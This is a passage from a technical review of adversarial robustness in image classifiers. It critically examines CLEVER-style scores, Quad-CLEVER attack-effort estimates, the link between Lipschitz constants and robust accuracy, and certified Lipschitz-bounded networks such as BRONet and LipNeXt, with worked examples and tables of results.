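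The ImageNet comparison included only five networks. The correlation with RobustBench was 0.8 for GREAT Score and 0.6 for AutoAttack on generated images. These values come from the text and are confirmed by the published scores, though a table caption gives different ones.

### A different quantity with the same name

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, report that CLEVER ranks four CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as a Lipschitz measure. But the value they call CLEVER is the largest gradient norm among 100 points sampled within 0.1 of the image. They don't divide the margin by it, so a higher value means a less robust network, the reverse of a real CLEVER score.

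Their own measure uses the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the network's output probabilities change as the image moves in each direction. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, F, measures this sensitivity in the direction where it is greatest. They average either F or 1/F over the images, and the table gives both averages along with the success rates of the CW and PGD attacks. All four networks were adversarially trained with CW.

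| Network | Gradient norm at the image | Largest of 100 norms ("CLEVER") | Average F | Average 1/F | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.47 | 2.93 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 1.99 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.07 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

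The first two columns rank the networks identically, as Zhang and colleagues say, but this is hardly a test, because one column is the gradient norm at the image and the other is the maximum of gradient norms sampled very close by. The sampled norm has a rank correlation of 0.8 with CW's success rate and 0.4 with PGD's.

The attack results are too imprecise to support much more. Every success rate in the table fits a whole number of images out of 66, 74, 77 or 84, which suggests that each network was tested on about 100 images, minus those it misclassified. PGD's success rates against DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 would then be 73 out of 77 and 64 out of 66, a difference that chance could easily produce. The PGD results show only that VGG16 is more robust than the rest.

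Zhang and colleagues point out that the average of 1/F ranks the networks as CW does, while the average of F ranks them as the gradient norms do. Both averages come from the same values of F, but they rank ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 differently because the average of F depends mostly on the most sensitive images and the average of 1/F on the least sensitive ones. For VGG16 the average of 1/F is nearly 100,000, so a few images with F close to zero must account for most of it. The match between the 1/F ranking and the CW ranking on four networks may well be luck.

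A gradient norm without the margin is a poor way to compare networks trained on different tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on a collection of chest X-rays. The sampled gradient norm was 2.29 for ImageNet and 5.43 for the X-rays, which would make the ImageNet network look more than twice as robust. But the CW attack succeeded on 95% of the ImageNet images and 37% of the X-rays.

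The evidence for the gradient norm is somewhat better on MNIST. Across the four architectures without adversarial training, the norm rose with PGD's success rate, from a norm of 0.40 and a success rate of 1% for VGG16 to 11.99 and 96% for DenseNet-121.

One of the paper's numbers is certainly wrong. In a test of whether adversarial training lowers the sampled norm on ResNet-18, the paper reports a norm of 0.02 before training and 2.02 after, a hundredfold increase, but the same table lists a reduction of 42.61%. That percentage would require a starting value of about 3.5, and another table gives 5.09 for the same kind of network. Adversarial training probably did reduce the norm, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

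### Predicting how long an attack will take

The most successful relative of CLEVER predicts an attack's effort instead of a safe distance. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, studied attacks that make a pedestrian disappear from the output of YOLOv8s, a system that finds objects in photographs. Their estimate, Quad-CLEVER, starts from a margin g, the logarithm of the detector's confidence in a person minus the logarithm of its detection threshold. Let b be the length of the margin's gradient at the image and κ the curvature in the direction of steepest descent. The estimate is

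2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

which is the distance at which a parabola with that starting height, slope and curvature reaches zero. For example, if the margin in that direction is 4 − 5t + t², then g = 4, b = 5 and κ = 2. The estimate is 8/(5 + 3) = 1, which is exact, while dividing the margin by the slope would give 0.8.

Like the original score, Quad-CLEVER divides a margin by a slope, but it takes no random samples and fits no Weibull distribution. It needs the curvature only at the image and in one direction, whereas second-order CLEVER needs the largest curvature in a whole ball. The result isn't a lower bound, and Xu and colleagues state that it is not a certified radius.

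They ran TOG, an attack designed for object detectors, and a version of PGD for up to 500 iterations each. For each image, they recorded the first iteration at which the detector stopped detecting at least one person, then compared that count with the lowest estimate among the people in the image.

| Dataset | Spearman correlation, PGD | Spearman correlation, TOG |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (driving scenes) | 0.975 | 0.607 |
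| EventPed (pedestrians, often at night or partly hidden) | 0.922 | 0.701 |

(A separate table gives 0.929 and 0.735 for EventPed.)

These are the highest correlations in any of the studies, but the test with PGD is easy. The attack used a step size of 0.005 in the ℓ2 norm. If every step has that length, as is usual for this kind of PGD, the number of steps is close to the distance travelled divided by 0.005. Quad-CLEVER estimates how far one must move down the gradient, and the PGD step count is roughly proportional to that distance. TOG follows a different objective, so the lower correlations with it are a better guide to how the estimate would do with an unfamiliar attack.

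Xu and colleagues also compared which images fell in the hardest fifth under each method. On BDD100K, Quad-CLEVER's group overlapped with PGD's by 85%, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the two attacks' groups overlapped by 71%. On EventPed, the overlap was 73% between Quad-CLEVER and PGD and 80% between the two attacks. Some images thus seem to be hard under several methods, and a calculation on the unaltered image can find many of them.

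They used this to give hard images more iterations and easy ones fewer. Compared with dividing the same total number of iterations equally among the images, this raised PGD's success rate on BDD100K by about three percentage points and TOG's by 1.5 points. On EventPed, both gains were below one point. An attacker can use a rough ordering like this even if every individual distance is wrong, but it isn't enough for someone who relies on a score as a safe radius.

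## Do networks with smaller Lipschitz constants withstand attacks better?

In many papers, networks with smaller estimated Lipschitz constants tend to classify more images correctly under attack. These papers report the constant without the margin and treat a smaller constant as a sign of robustness. But the constant alone can't measure robustness, because a network's constant can shrink without any of its predictions changing.

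### Different constants, same decisions

Suppose a network's margin is a linear function of the input, with a value of 8 at some image and a Lipschitz constant of 16. The decision boundary is then 8/16 = 0.5 away from the image. Dividing every logit by 100 reduces the Lipschitz constant to 0.16, but it also reduces the margin to 0.08, so the network's decisions and the distance to the boundary stay the same.

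| Network | Margin | Constant | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 16 | 0.5 |
| A, logits divided by 100 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

B's constant is a quarter of A's, yet an attacker has to move an input only half as far to fool B. After the division by 100, A has the smallest constant but is no more robust than before. CLEVER uses the ratio of margin to constant, which gives the right distance in all three rows because the factor of 100 cancels.

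Dividing the logits by 100 does change the softmax probabilities. With two classes, reducing the margin from 8 to 0.08 lowers the predicted class's probability from 99.97% to 52%. A small Lipschitz constant may therefore mean only that the network's predictions have low confidence.

Multiplying all the logits by a positive factor that varies from input to input also preserves the predictions, but this factor doesn't cancel in the ratio. Take a two-class network with the margin 3 − t and an image at t = 0. The boundary is at t = 3, and the ratio gives 3. Multiplying both logits by (3 − t)² turns the margin into (3 − t)³, which has the same sign as 3 − t everywhere. The margin at the image is now 27, and the steepest slope in a ball of radius R is 3(3 + R)². The best choice of R gives a radius of only about 0.67, although an attacker must still move the image a distance of 3 to reach the boundary.

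### Why smoothness and accuracy are compatible

The usual case for small constants comes from Yang and colleagues' *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They call a dataset r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. On such a dataset, a smooth classifier can be both accurate and robust. To see why, define a margin from distances:

g(x) = distance to the nearest image of another class − distance to the nearest image of x's own class

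Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so the Lipschitz constant of g is at most 2. At an image in the dataset, the second distance is 0 and the first is at least 2r. The certified radius is therefore at least 2r/2 = r.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured these distances. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.211 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, which gives r = 0.105. The standard attack budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. So there is a classifier that labels every training image correctly, even under any attack of up to three times the standard budget.

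But that classifier does badly on new images. When Park and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 test image the label of its nearest training image in ℓ∞ distance, they got only 18% right. Random guessing would get 10%. (One of their tables lists 81.77% as the accuracy, but another shows that this is the error rate.) They conclude that separation isn't enough and that images of the same class must also lie close together.

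The argument also doesn't imply that a robust network has to be smooth. The one-dimensional margin from the first section has a large constant but is robust, because it is steep only on the side that leads away from the boundary. Only measurements can show whether trained networks with smaller constants are more robust.

Yang and colleagues measured smoothness with an empirical Lipschitz estimate, averaged over n images:

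(1/n) Σ max over δ of ‖f(x_i + δ) − f(x_i)‖₁ / ‖δ‖_∞

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that Yang and colleagues found robustly trained networks to be smoother than networks with standard training, and it repeats the measurement on a wider range of networks. For each image, the measurement finds, by search, the permitted change with the largest ratio of output change to input change. The numerator adds up the sizes of the changes in all the outputs, so it is at least as large as the change in any one margin.

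### The RobustBench networks

Croce and colleagues varied both points in the quotient. For each of 256 CIFAR-10 images, they used 50 steps of a procedure like PGD to search for the pair within 8/255 of the image that gave the largest quotient.

Croce and colleagues first compared networks with the same architecture, WRN-28-10, layer by layer. The RobustBench collection had ten defended networks of this type, with robust accuracies from 55% to 63%. An undefended network, with a robust accuracy of 0%, was the least smooth at every layer. Two of the most robust networks were the smoothest at the output but among the least smooth in the middle layers. The researchers suggest this may be because those two use a different activation function.

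Lipschitz constants measured at middle layers indicate little about robustness. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 makes the constant measured just after the first of these layers ten times larger, but the network still computes the same function.

To compare networks with different output scales, Croce and colleagues also computed an "angular" constant after rescaling each output vector to length 1. Dividing every logit by 100 has no effect on this constant, but adding the same number to every logit changes it, even though all decisions stay the same. Suppose a step to the boundary changes two logits from (3, 1) to (2, 2). The rescaled outputs change by 0.63 in total, but by only 0.014 if both logits are 100 higher throughout.

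To compare the Lipschitz constant with robust accuracy, they used the output layer and no longer limited themselves to one architecture. They plotted a subset of the 39 ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks in the collection and report a "clear relationship" between the two, but give no correlation coefficient.

Some of that relationship could come from the scale of the logits. Croce and colleagues found that most of the robust networks were significantly underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points for the robust networks and 4 for the undefended one, which was overconfident. Correcting this required enlarging the logits of most robust networks and shrinking those of the undefended one, which would also bring the networks' Lipschitz constants closer together.

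To see how much scale could matter, suppose an undefended network has an average margin of 10 and a constant of 1,000, and a robust one has a margin of 2 and a constant of 40. The constants differ by a factor of 25, but the ratios of margin to constant, 0.01 and 0.05, differ by a factor of 5. A simple check would be to divide each network's constant by its average margin and see how much of the plotted relationship remains.

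### One training method at five settings

The RobustBench networks also differ in size, training data and many other respects. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, provide a narrower comparison. Their method, SEAT, is a fast form of adversarial training that takes a single gradient step to find each adversarial example. It penalises the network when the loss ℓ is far from linear near a training image:

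λ · | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x) |

One study trained CIFAR-10 networks with five values of the weight λ and recorded the smallest and largest average ratios that a search found using Yang and colleagues' formula.

| λ | Smallest ratio | Largest ratio | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.31 | 286.64 | 88.41% | 46.29% |
| 0.1 | 23.05 | 293.50 | 86.68% | 48.31% |
| 0.3 | 21.26 | 268.51 | 82.16% | 50.27% |
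| 0.5 | 20.33 | 260.11 | 81.12% | 52.47% |
| 0.7 | 21.72 | 277.85 | 81.22% | 51.55% |

The network with the smallest constant has the highest robust accuracy, and the rank correlation between constant and robust accuracy is −0.8. Five networks ranked at random would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower 8 times in 120. But the largest and smallest constants differ by only 13%, and Li and Yu give a single value for each setting, so differences between training runs could explain some of the ranking. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increased both the constant and the robust accuracy.

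The benefit of the penalty also depends on the attack. In another experiment, Li and Yu removed the penalty from a version of SEAT that also had another regulariser. Robust accuracy fell by 8.0 percentage points under PGD and 3.6 under AutoAttack, but rose by 1.9 under the CW attack.

Li and Yu expect the penalty to reduce the Lipschitz constant, but it doesn't penalise steepness directly. For example, a loss of 1,000t is linear, so its penalty is zero even though its constant is 1,000. They justify their expectation with an upper bound on the loss's constant that has two terms, one for the departure from linearity and one for the slope at the image. The penalty reduces only the first term. The table also gives constants for the network's outputs, not for its loss.

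They also call the two ratios in the table a lower and an upper bound. But the largest ratio that a search finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The true minimum is 0, because a ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost any image, and with 3,072 inputs and only ten outputs, some directions in that region change no output. The search for the minimum stopped at about 20, far above the true value. The search for the maximum may have worked better, but the table doesn't show how close it came.

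### Adversarial Feature Alignment

Park and colleagues developed Adversarial Feature Alignment (AFA), which trains a network to place images of the same class close together in its last hidden layer, even after an attack has altered them. They compared it with other training methods on ResNet-18 networks. Every form of adversarial training they tested gave a smaller Lipschitz constant than ordinary training, and on CIFAR-10 AFA's was distinctly smaller than the rest. AFA also had the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at 52.1%, compared with 49.6% for the next best method.

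On CIFAR-100, AFA again did best under AutoAttack, with 19.0% against 17.2%. But Park and colleagues claim a clearly smaller constant only for CIFAR-10, so the most robust network on CIFAR-100 may not be the one with the smallest constant. The ranking also depends on the attack, since a rival method did slightly better than AFA under PGD, with 30.5% against 30.0%.

Their constant isn't directly comparable with the others because it is the largest ratio found for any image in ten runs of a 20-step search, whereas Yang and colleagues' formula averages over images. A single unusual image can therefore determine their constant for a whole network, even if the network is smooth around every other image.

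Park and colleagues also report how often the network is correct at the steepest points the search finds. This differs from robust accuracy because the steepest change may increase the margin instead of reducing it, so a network could do well on this test and still be easy to attack. In the one-dimensional example, a search for the largest ratio would go left, where the slope is 6 and the prediction never changes.

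### Evidence from 2026

*Does Order Matter*, by More, Das and colleagues (2026), is a theoretical study of networks that fit noisy labels. Let e be the root mean square error on unaltered training examples, L the Lipschitz constant and ρ the attack's ℓ2 budget. An attack can change each output by at most Lρ, so the mean squared error on attacked training examples is at most

(e + Lρ)²

No predictor can have an expected squared error on new data below σ², the variance of the label noise. Suppose σ² = 0.25, e = 0.2 and Lρ = 0.1. The error is then at most 0.09 on attacked training examples but at least 0.25 on new examples. Reducing L lowers the first bound but not the second. A network with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore resist attacks on its training data and still do worse on new data.

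More and colleagues then derive a minimum for L. A gap of this size between training and test error is possible only if the functions considered are complex enough, which requires a large enough L. Their first bound grows as n^(1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each, so n^(1/d) is about 1.0035. Doubling the number of images would raise it by only about 0.02%, so the bound is almost no help in explaining the differences between real image networks.

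A second bound depends on ρ, but it applies only if the training error is below σ² by more than 2C·n^(−1/d), for a constant C that More and colleagues don't specify. The labels lie between −1 and 1, so the difference between σ² and the training error is less than 1. Even if C were 1, the condition would require more than 2^3,072 CIFAR-10 images. More and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

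The gradient norms sampled in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of Fisher information, described in the previous section, give only mixed support for the idea that smoother networks are more robust.

### The same search on both sides

Yang and colleagues' formula requires a maximum, which the later studies estimate by following gradients within a small ball around the image. PGD searches for adversarial examples in the same way. If masked gradients stop both searches, the estimated constant will be too small and the measured robust accuracy too high. Together, these errors would look like evidence that smoother networks are more robust.

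The error in measured robust accuracy can be large. Park and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive loss, which groups images by class, and without adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy was 17.9% under PGD but only 0.02% under AutoAttack. A study that used PGD alone would have ranked this network well above one with a true robust accuracy of 10%.

This objection is weaker for RobustBench. Its rules exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, and AutoAttack includes the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The Lipschitz estimate still comes from a gradient search, so gradient masking could make it too small. But if AutoAttack measures robust accuracy correctly, a network with masked gradients would have a small estimate and low robust accuracy, which would weaken the reported relationship instead of creating it.

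Li and Yu use PGD by default, so the objection applies more strongly to them. They did test for gradient masking. The Square Attack left SEAT's robust accuracy at 51.8%, higher than the 49.6% that PGD left, as one would expect from a network with useful gradients. However, for a network trained with PGD, they report 37.9% under the Square Attack and 43.4% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes the Square Attack, so it can't leave more images correctly classified than the Square Attack alone. The comparison is therefore flawed, because the two results must come from different networks or attack settings.

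The two measurements would still be related even if the search were perfect. If an attack reduces a margin of 8 to zero with a change of 8/255, the margin's Lipschitz constant within that distance of the image is at least 8 ÷ (8/255) = 255. Every successful attack thus puts a lower bound on the constant near the image it changes. Some correlation between robust accuracy and the ratio of margin to constant therefore follows from the definitions.

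A method that doesn't use gradient ascent would be a better check. LipMIP can compute the exact constant for very small networks, and a failed search can't make a certified upper bound too small. If networks with smaller constants by these measures still had higher robust accuracy, a search failure shared by the Lipschitz estimate and the attack couldn't explain the result.

### Does adversarial training cause both?

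Adversarial training repeatedly finds a change to a training image, within the attack budget, that increases the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. This directly improves resistance to the attack. It also discourages large changes in the output near the training images, which lowers the estimated Lipschitz constant. Robustness and a small constant could therefore be correlated across networks even if the small constant contributed nothing to robustness.

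A smaller constant certainly helps if it makes an image's certified radius larger than the attack's budget. But this guarantee probably covers few images on the networks in these comparisons. Li and Yu's smoothest network had an average constant of 260, so within 8/255 its outputs could change by about 8.2 in total. If the outputs are logits, a typical image would need a margin above 8.2 to be safe, which implies a probability above 99% for the predicted class. Few images are likely to reach that level, because robust networks tend to be underconfident. Yet this network classified 52% of test images correctly under attack.

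Li and Yu used the same architecture and dataset at all five settings of λ, which rules out some alternative explanations. But λ also affects the adversarial examples used in training, because SEAT includes the penalty when it searches for them. The penalty might therefore have improved robustness by producing better training examples, with the smaller Lipschitz constant as a side effect. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell by seven percentage points between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5.

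A controlled test must change the steepness of the margin without using adversarial examples. Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz regularisation does this, and it made the network harder to fool on the one image described earlier. Networks designed to have small constants allow the same test on a larger scale. Either test would require training several copies of each network, comparing networks with similar accuracy on unaltered images, and dividing each constant by the margin so that the scale of the logits has no effect.

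An equally informative experiment would do the opposite and train a network on adversarial examples while rewarding steep slopes that lead away from the decision boundary, so that its Lipschitz constant stayed large relative to its margins. If robust accuracy rose as much as it does with ordinary adversarial training, the smaller constant that ordinary adversarial training produces would be a by-product and not the reason it works.

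## Do Lipschitz bounds and attacks agree on networks trained to have small constants?

On an ordinary deep network, the product of the layers' norms is far too large to be a useful Lipschitz bound. But if a designer keeps every layer's norm at or below 1, the product is at most 1 no matter how many layers there are. A single run of such a network on any image gives a certified radius for that image. The question is how far this radius lies below the distance at which attacks succeed.

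### Where the square root of 2 comes from

Suppose a network has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1, counting all its logits together. A change δ to the image then moves the list of logits by a distance of at most ‖δ‖. If the logit of the predicted class changes by u and that of a rival by v, then u² + v² ≤ ‖δ‖². The margin changes by u − v, and the worst case is u = −‖δ‖/√2 and v = ‖δ‖/√2, which lowers the margin by √2‖δ‖. The certified radius is therefore

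radius = margin / √2

or margin/(√2 L) for a network with constant L. A margin of 0.4 gives a radius of 0.28 when L is 1.

The factor depends on whether the Lipschitz constant bounds the logits jointly or separately. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) points out that it rises to 2 if each class has its own network with a constant of 1, because one logit can then fall by ‖δ‖ while another rises by ‖δ‖. The factor is also 2 for a single network in the ℓ∞ norm, where the bound limits each logit separately.

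*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which implies a margin of about 0.34.

### Training for a margin

A Lipschitz constant of 1 guarantees little robustness if the margins are close to zero. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama addressed this in 2018 with Lipschitz-margin training. As Brau and colleagues formulate it, the method subtracts √2 L ε from the correct class's logit before computing the usual loss, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and ε is the radius the designer wants to certify. A network with a larger constant therefore needs larger margins to reach the same loss.

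For example, if L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the method subtracts 0.71 from the correct logit. An image with a correct logit of 1.2 and a rival logit of 0.7 is classified correctly, but the subtraction lowers the correct logit to 0.49, so the loss treats the image as an error and pushes the margin up. Multiplying all the logits by 10 would not help, because L and the subtracted amount would also grow tenfold.

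Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated an upper bound on the network's L during training. Most later designs fix L at 1 beforehand and train only the margin.

### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so orthogonal layers can't have the poor alignment with each other that loosens the layer-product bound on ordinary networks.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) used an iterative procedure from 1971 to make their weight matrices orthogonal. In its simplest version, each round replaces every singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. They ran two or three rounds at each training step and at least 15 at the end. Dividing a matrix by its largest singular value takes less computation and also limits the norm to 1. But it usually leaves the other singular values below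 1, so the layer shrinks some changes to its input and the bound becomes loose again.

### Huster's objection and sorting activations

Limiting the norms also limits which functions a network can compute. Huster and colleagues proved in 2018 that ReLU networks whose layers have an ∞-norm of at most 1 can't even approximate the absolute value function, |t|. Anil and colleagues proved a similar result for the 2-norm. The slope of |t| is 1 or −1 almost everywhere, so a network that represents it must have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Since no layer can lengthen the gradient during backpropagation, the gradient must keep its length through every layer. An inactive ReLU removes its component of the gradient, so every unit that affects the output must always be active. This makes the network linear, so it can't represent |t|.

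The usual ReLU formula shows the problem:

|t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t)

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |t| with first-layer weights (1, −1) and second-layer weights (1, 1). Both weight vectors have length √2, so the product of their lengths is 2, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1. Scaling each layer to length 1 gives |t|/2, which halves every margin.

Anil and colleagues solved this with GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the gradient's length. With groups of two, which they call MaxMin, a network can compute |t| exactly using two layers of norm 1. The first layer computes t/√2 and −t/√2, MaxMin sorts these into |t|/√2 and −|t|/√2, and the second layer combines them into |t| with weights (1/√2, −1/√2).

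They measured the difference by training three-layer networks to fit a cone of slope 1, where a perfect fit scores 1. With 128 inputs, networks using ReLU scored 0.51, those using MaxMin scored 0.87, and those sorting the entire layer scored 1.00. With 512 inputs, the scores were 0.46, 0.72 and 1.00.

They also proved that GroupSort networks with weights limited in the ∞-norm can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but they left the 2-norm case open. Brau and colleagues add that Murari and colleagues have since proved a similar result for ReLU networks with skip connections. Huster's objection thus applies to plain stacks of norm-limited ReLU layers, not to Lipschitz-bounded networks in general.

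### The strongest recent designs

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build each weight matrix from an unrestricted matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This matrix reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged, so it is orthogonal by construction. Their network, BRONet, applies the same formula to convolutions after a Fourier transform. They argue that a network with a small constant can't give every image a large margin, so their loss puts less weight on images whose margins are already large, which leaves more capacity for the rest.

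Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use no convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They prove that, assuming the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution with one filter per channel preserves distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Its optimiser updates these matrices directly while keeping them orthogonal, which takes so little computation that Hu et al. could train networks with up to two billion parameters.

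The table gives each network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured on unaltered images, and its certified accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. AOL is an earlier design by Prach and Lampert. The last two networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
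| AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These radii are small. In ℓ2, 36/255 is about 0.14 and 108/255 about 0.42, while the CW attack needed an average change of about 0.2 on Weng and colleagues' undefended seven-layer network. Networks trained without extra images also trade accuracy at one radius for accuracy at another. AOL has the highest certified accuracy of the three at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is 10 to 13 points lower.

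On ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. A version trained for a radius of 1 certifies 22.4% at that radius, and its clean accuracy is 41.0%.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

In an early ℓ∞-norm comparison on MNIST, Anil and colleagues attacked small networks with FGSM and 200 steps of PGD, and separately plotted a proved lower bound on accuracy. The networks with MaxMin activations had higher clean accuracy and larger margins than those with ReLU, and withstood the attacks better.

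However, the plots are a poor measure of the gap because the certification rule printed in the paper is wrong. It accepts an image if its margin exceeds Kε/2, where K is the network's constant, but the factor of 2 for ℓ∞ means the margin must exceed 2Kε. For example, take a single input t and the logits Kt and −Kt. The margin is 2Kt and the boundary is at distance t, but the printed rule would certify a radius of almost 4t. The plotted bounds may still be valid if the code used a different rule.

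*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) reports CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack for two Lipschitz-bounded networks, SLL X-Large and LiResNet. Lai and colleagues list certified accuracies for both networks. Both papers give LiResNet's clean accuracy as 87.0%, so they probably describe the same network or two trained the same way.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Certified | Under AutoAttack | Gap, in points |
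|---|---|---|---|
| SLL X-Large, 36/255 | 64.8% | 70.3% | 5.5 |
| SLL X-Large, 72/255 | 55.7% | 65.4% | 9.7 |
| SLL X-Large, 108/255 | 47.1% | 60.2% | 13.1 |
| LiResNet, 36/255 | 78.1% | 82.3% | 4.2 |
| LiResNet, 72/255 | 66.1% | 76.4% | 10.3 |
| LiResNet, 108/255 | 53.1% | 69.6% | 16.5 |

LiResNet's true robust accuracy at 36/255 is therefore between 78.1% and 82.3%, and the gap is the share of images that were neither certified as robust nor successfully attacked. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced SLL, reports gaps of up to 4.5, 9.6 and 14.1 points at the same three radii, and up to 21.7 points at a radius of 1.

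A small gap in accuracy can accompany a large gap in distance. LiResNet certifies 78.1% of images at 36/255. AutoAttack reduces accuracy to that level only at a radius of about 62/255 (interpolated from the table), which is 1.7 times as large. For SLL X-Large the factor is about 2. The accuracy gap at 36/255 is only a few points because few images have a certified radius below 36/255 and an attack distance above it. Even so, a factor of 2 is far better than the factor of 13 between the average attack distance and the average certified radius on Zhang and colleagues' ordinary seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

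The gap probably comes mainly from certified radii that are too short rather than from weak attacks. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) suggests that its networks' true Lipschitz constants are smaller than the theoretical bound, which would explain why they did better under attack than their certificates implied. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) reports that different attacks tend to find the same adversarial examples on networks trained with a particular margin loss. This suggests the attacks work well on those networks, but they could all be missing the same smaller perturbations.

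Gradient masking by a steep staircase like Goodfellow's can't occur in a network with a small Lipschitz constant, because the slope of the ramps would exceed the constant. Flat regions are still possible, especially with ReLU.

A Lipschitz radius can be shorter than the distance to the boundary even if the margin is equally steep everywhere. Suppose the margin depends on one input t and always has a slope of 1 or −1. It is 3 at t = 0, falls to 1 at t = 2, rises to 2 at t = 3 and reaches zero at t = 5. Moving left from t = 0, it only rises. The Lipschitz radius at t = 0 is 3, but the boundary is 5 away. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks designed so that the score equals the distance to the boundary, which makes the certified radius exact.

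### The cost compared with adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks have no such certificate but can be much more robust under attack. The ten defended WRN-28-10 networks that Croce and colleagues examined had robust accuracies of 55% to 63% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Lai and colleagues report 21.0% for the larger BRONet on the same dataset and at the same ℓ∞ budget. This comparison puts BRONet at a disadvantage because it was trained to resist small ℓ2 changes.

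An ℓ2 comparison would be fairer, but RobustBench uses a budget of 0.5, while papers on Lipschitz-bounded networks mostly stop at 108/255, or 0.42. LiResNet had 69.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.42, so its accuracy at 0.5 can't be higher. Two defended networks in the GREAT Score study classified 87% and 89% of images correctly at 0.5. The accuracy gap in ℓ2 is therefore probably substantial, but its size is uncertain because those images were generated and may be easier than real test photographs.

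Brau and colleagues cite 74% as the best robust accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10, achieved by a network trained with 300 million generated images. They don't give the norm or budget, so this figure can't be compared with the certified ones. Generated images also help certified networks. They raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy to 92.7%, so the main drawback of certified networks is now lower robustness at larger budgets.

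### Why the ℓ∞ results are weaker

Converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 divides the radius by √3,072, or about 55. A certified ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, less than one intensity step in an 8-bit image. Certifying 8/255 this way would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, 12 times as large as 36/255.

The conversion also widens the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The larger BRONet still classified 68.8% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of about 111/255 to contain every perturbation that attack allows, and even with extra training images, BRONet certified only 54.5% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255.

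Building the network for ℓ∞ from the start avoids the conversion but loses the advantage of orthogonal layers. A layer has an ∞-norm of at most 1 if the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most 1. For example, a unit that averages two pixels meets this limit, and it preserves a change that raises both pixels equally but cancels one that raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The only square matrices that preserve the ℓ∞ size of every change are those that reorder the inputs and flip some of their signs, so any other square layer within the limit must shrink some changes. Anil and colleagues proved that deep sorting networks can still approximate the required functions, but found that networks with 2-norm limits are often easier to train.

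### When the certificate itself is wrong

These certificates are proved for exact arithmetic, and the code may not match the proofs. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but more images had adversarial examples within that distance than the certificate allowed.

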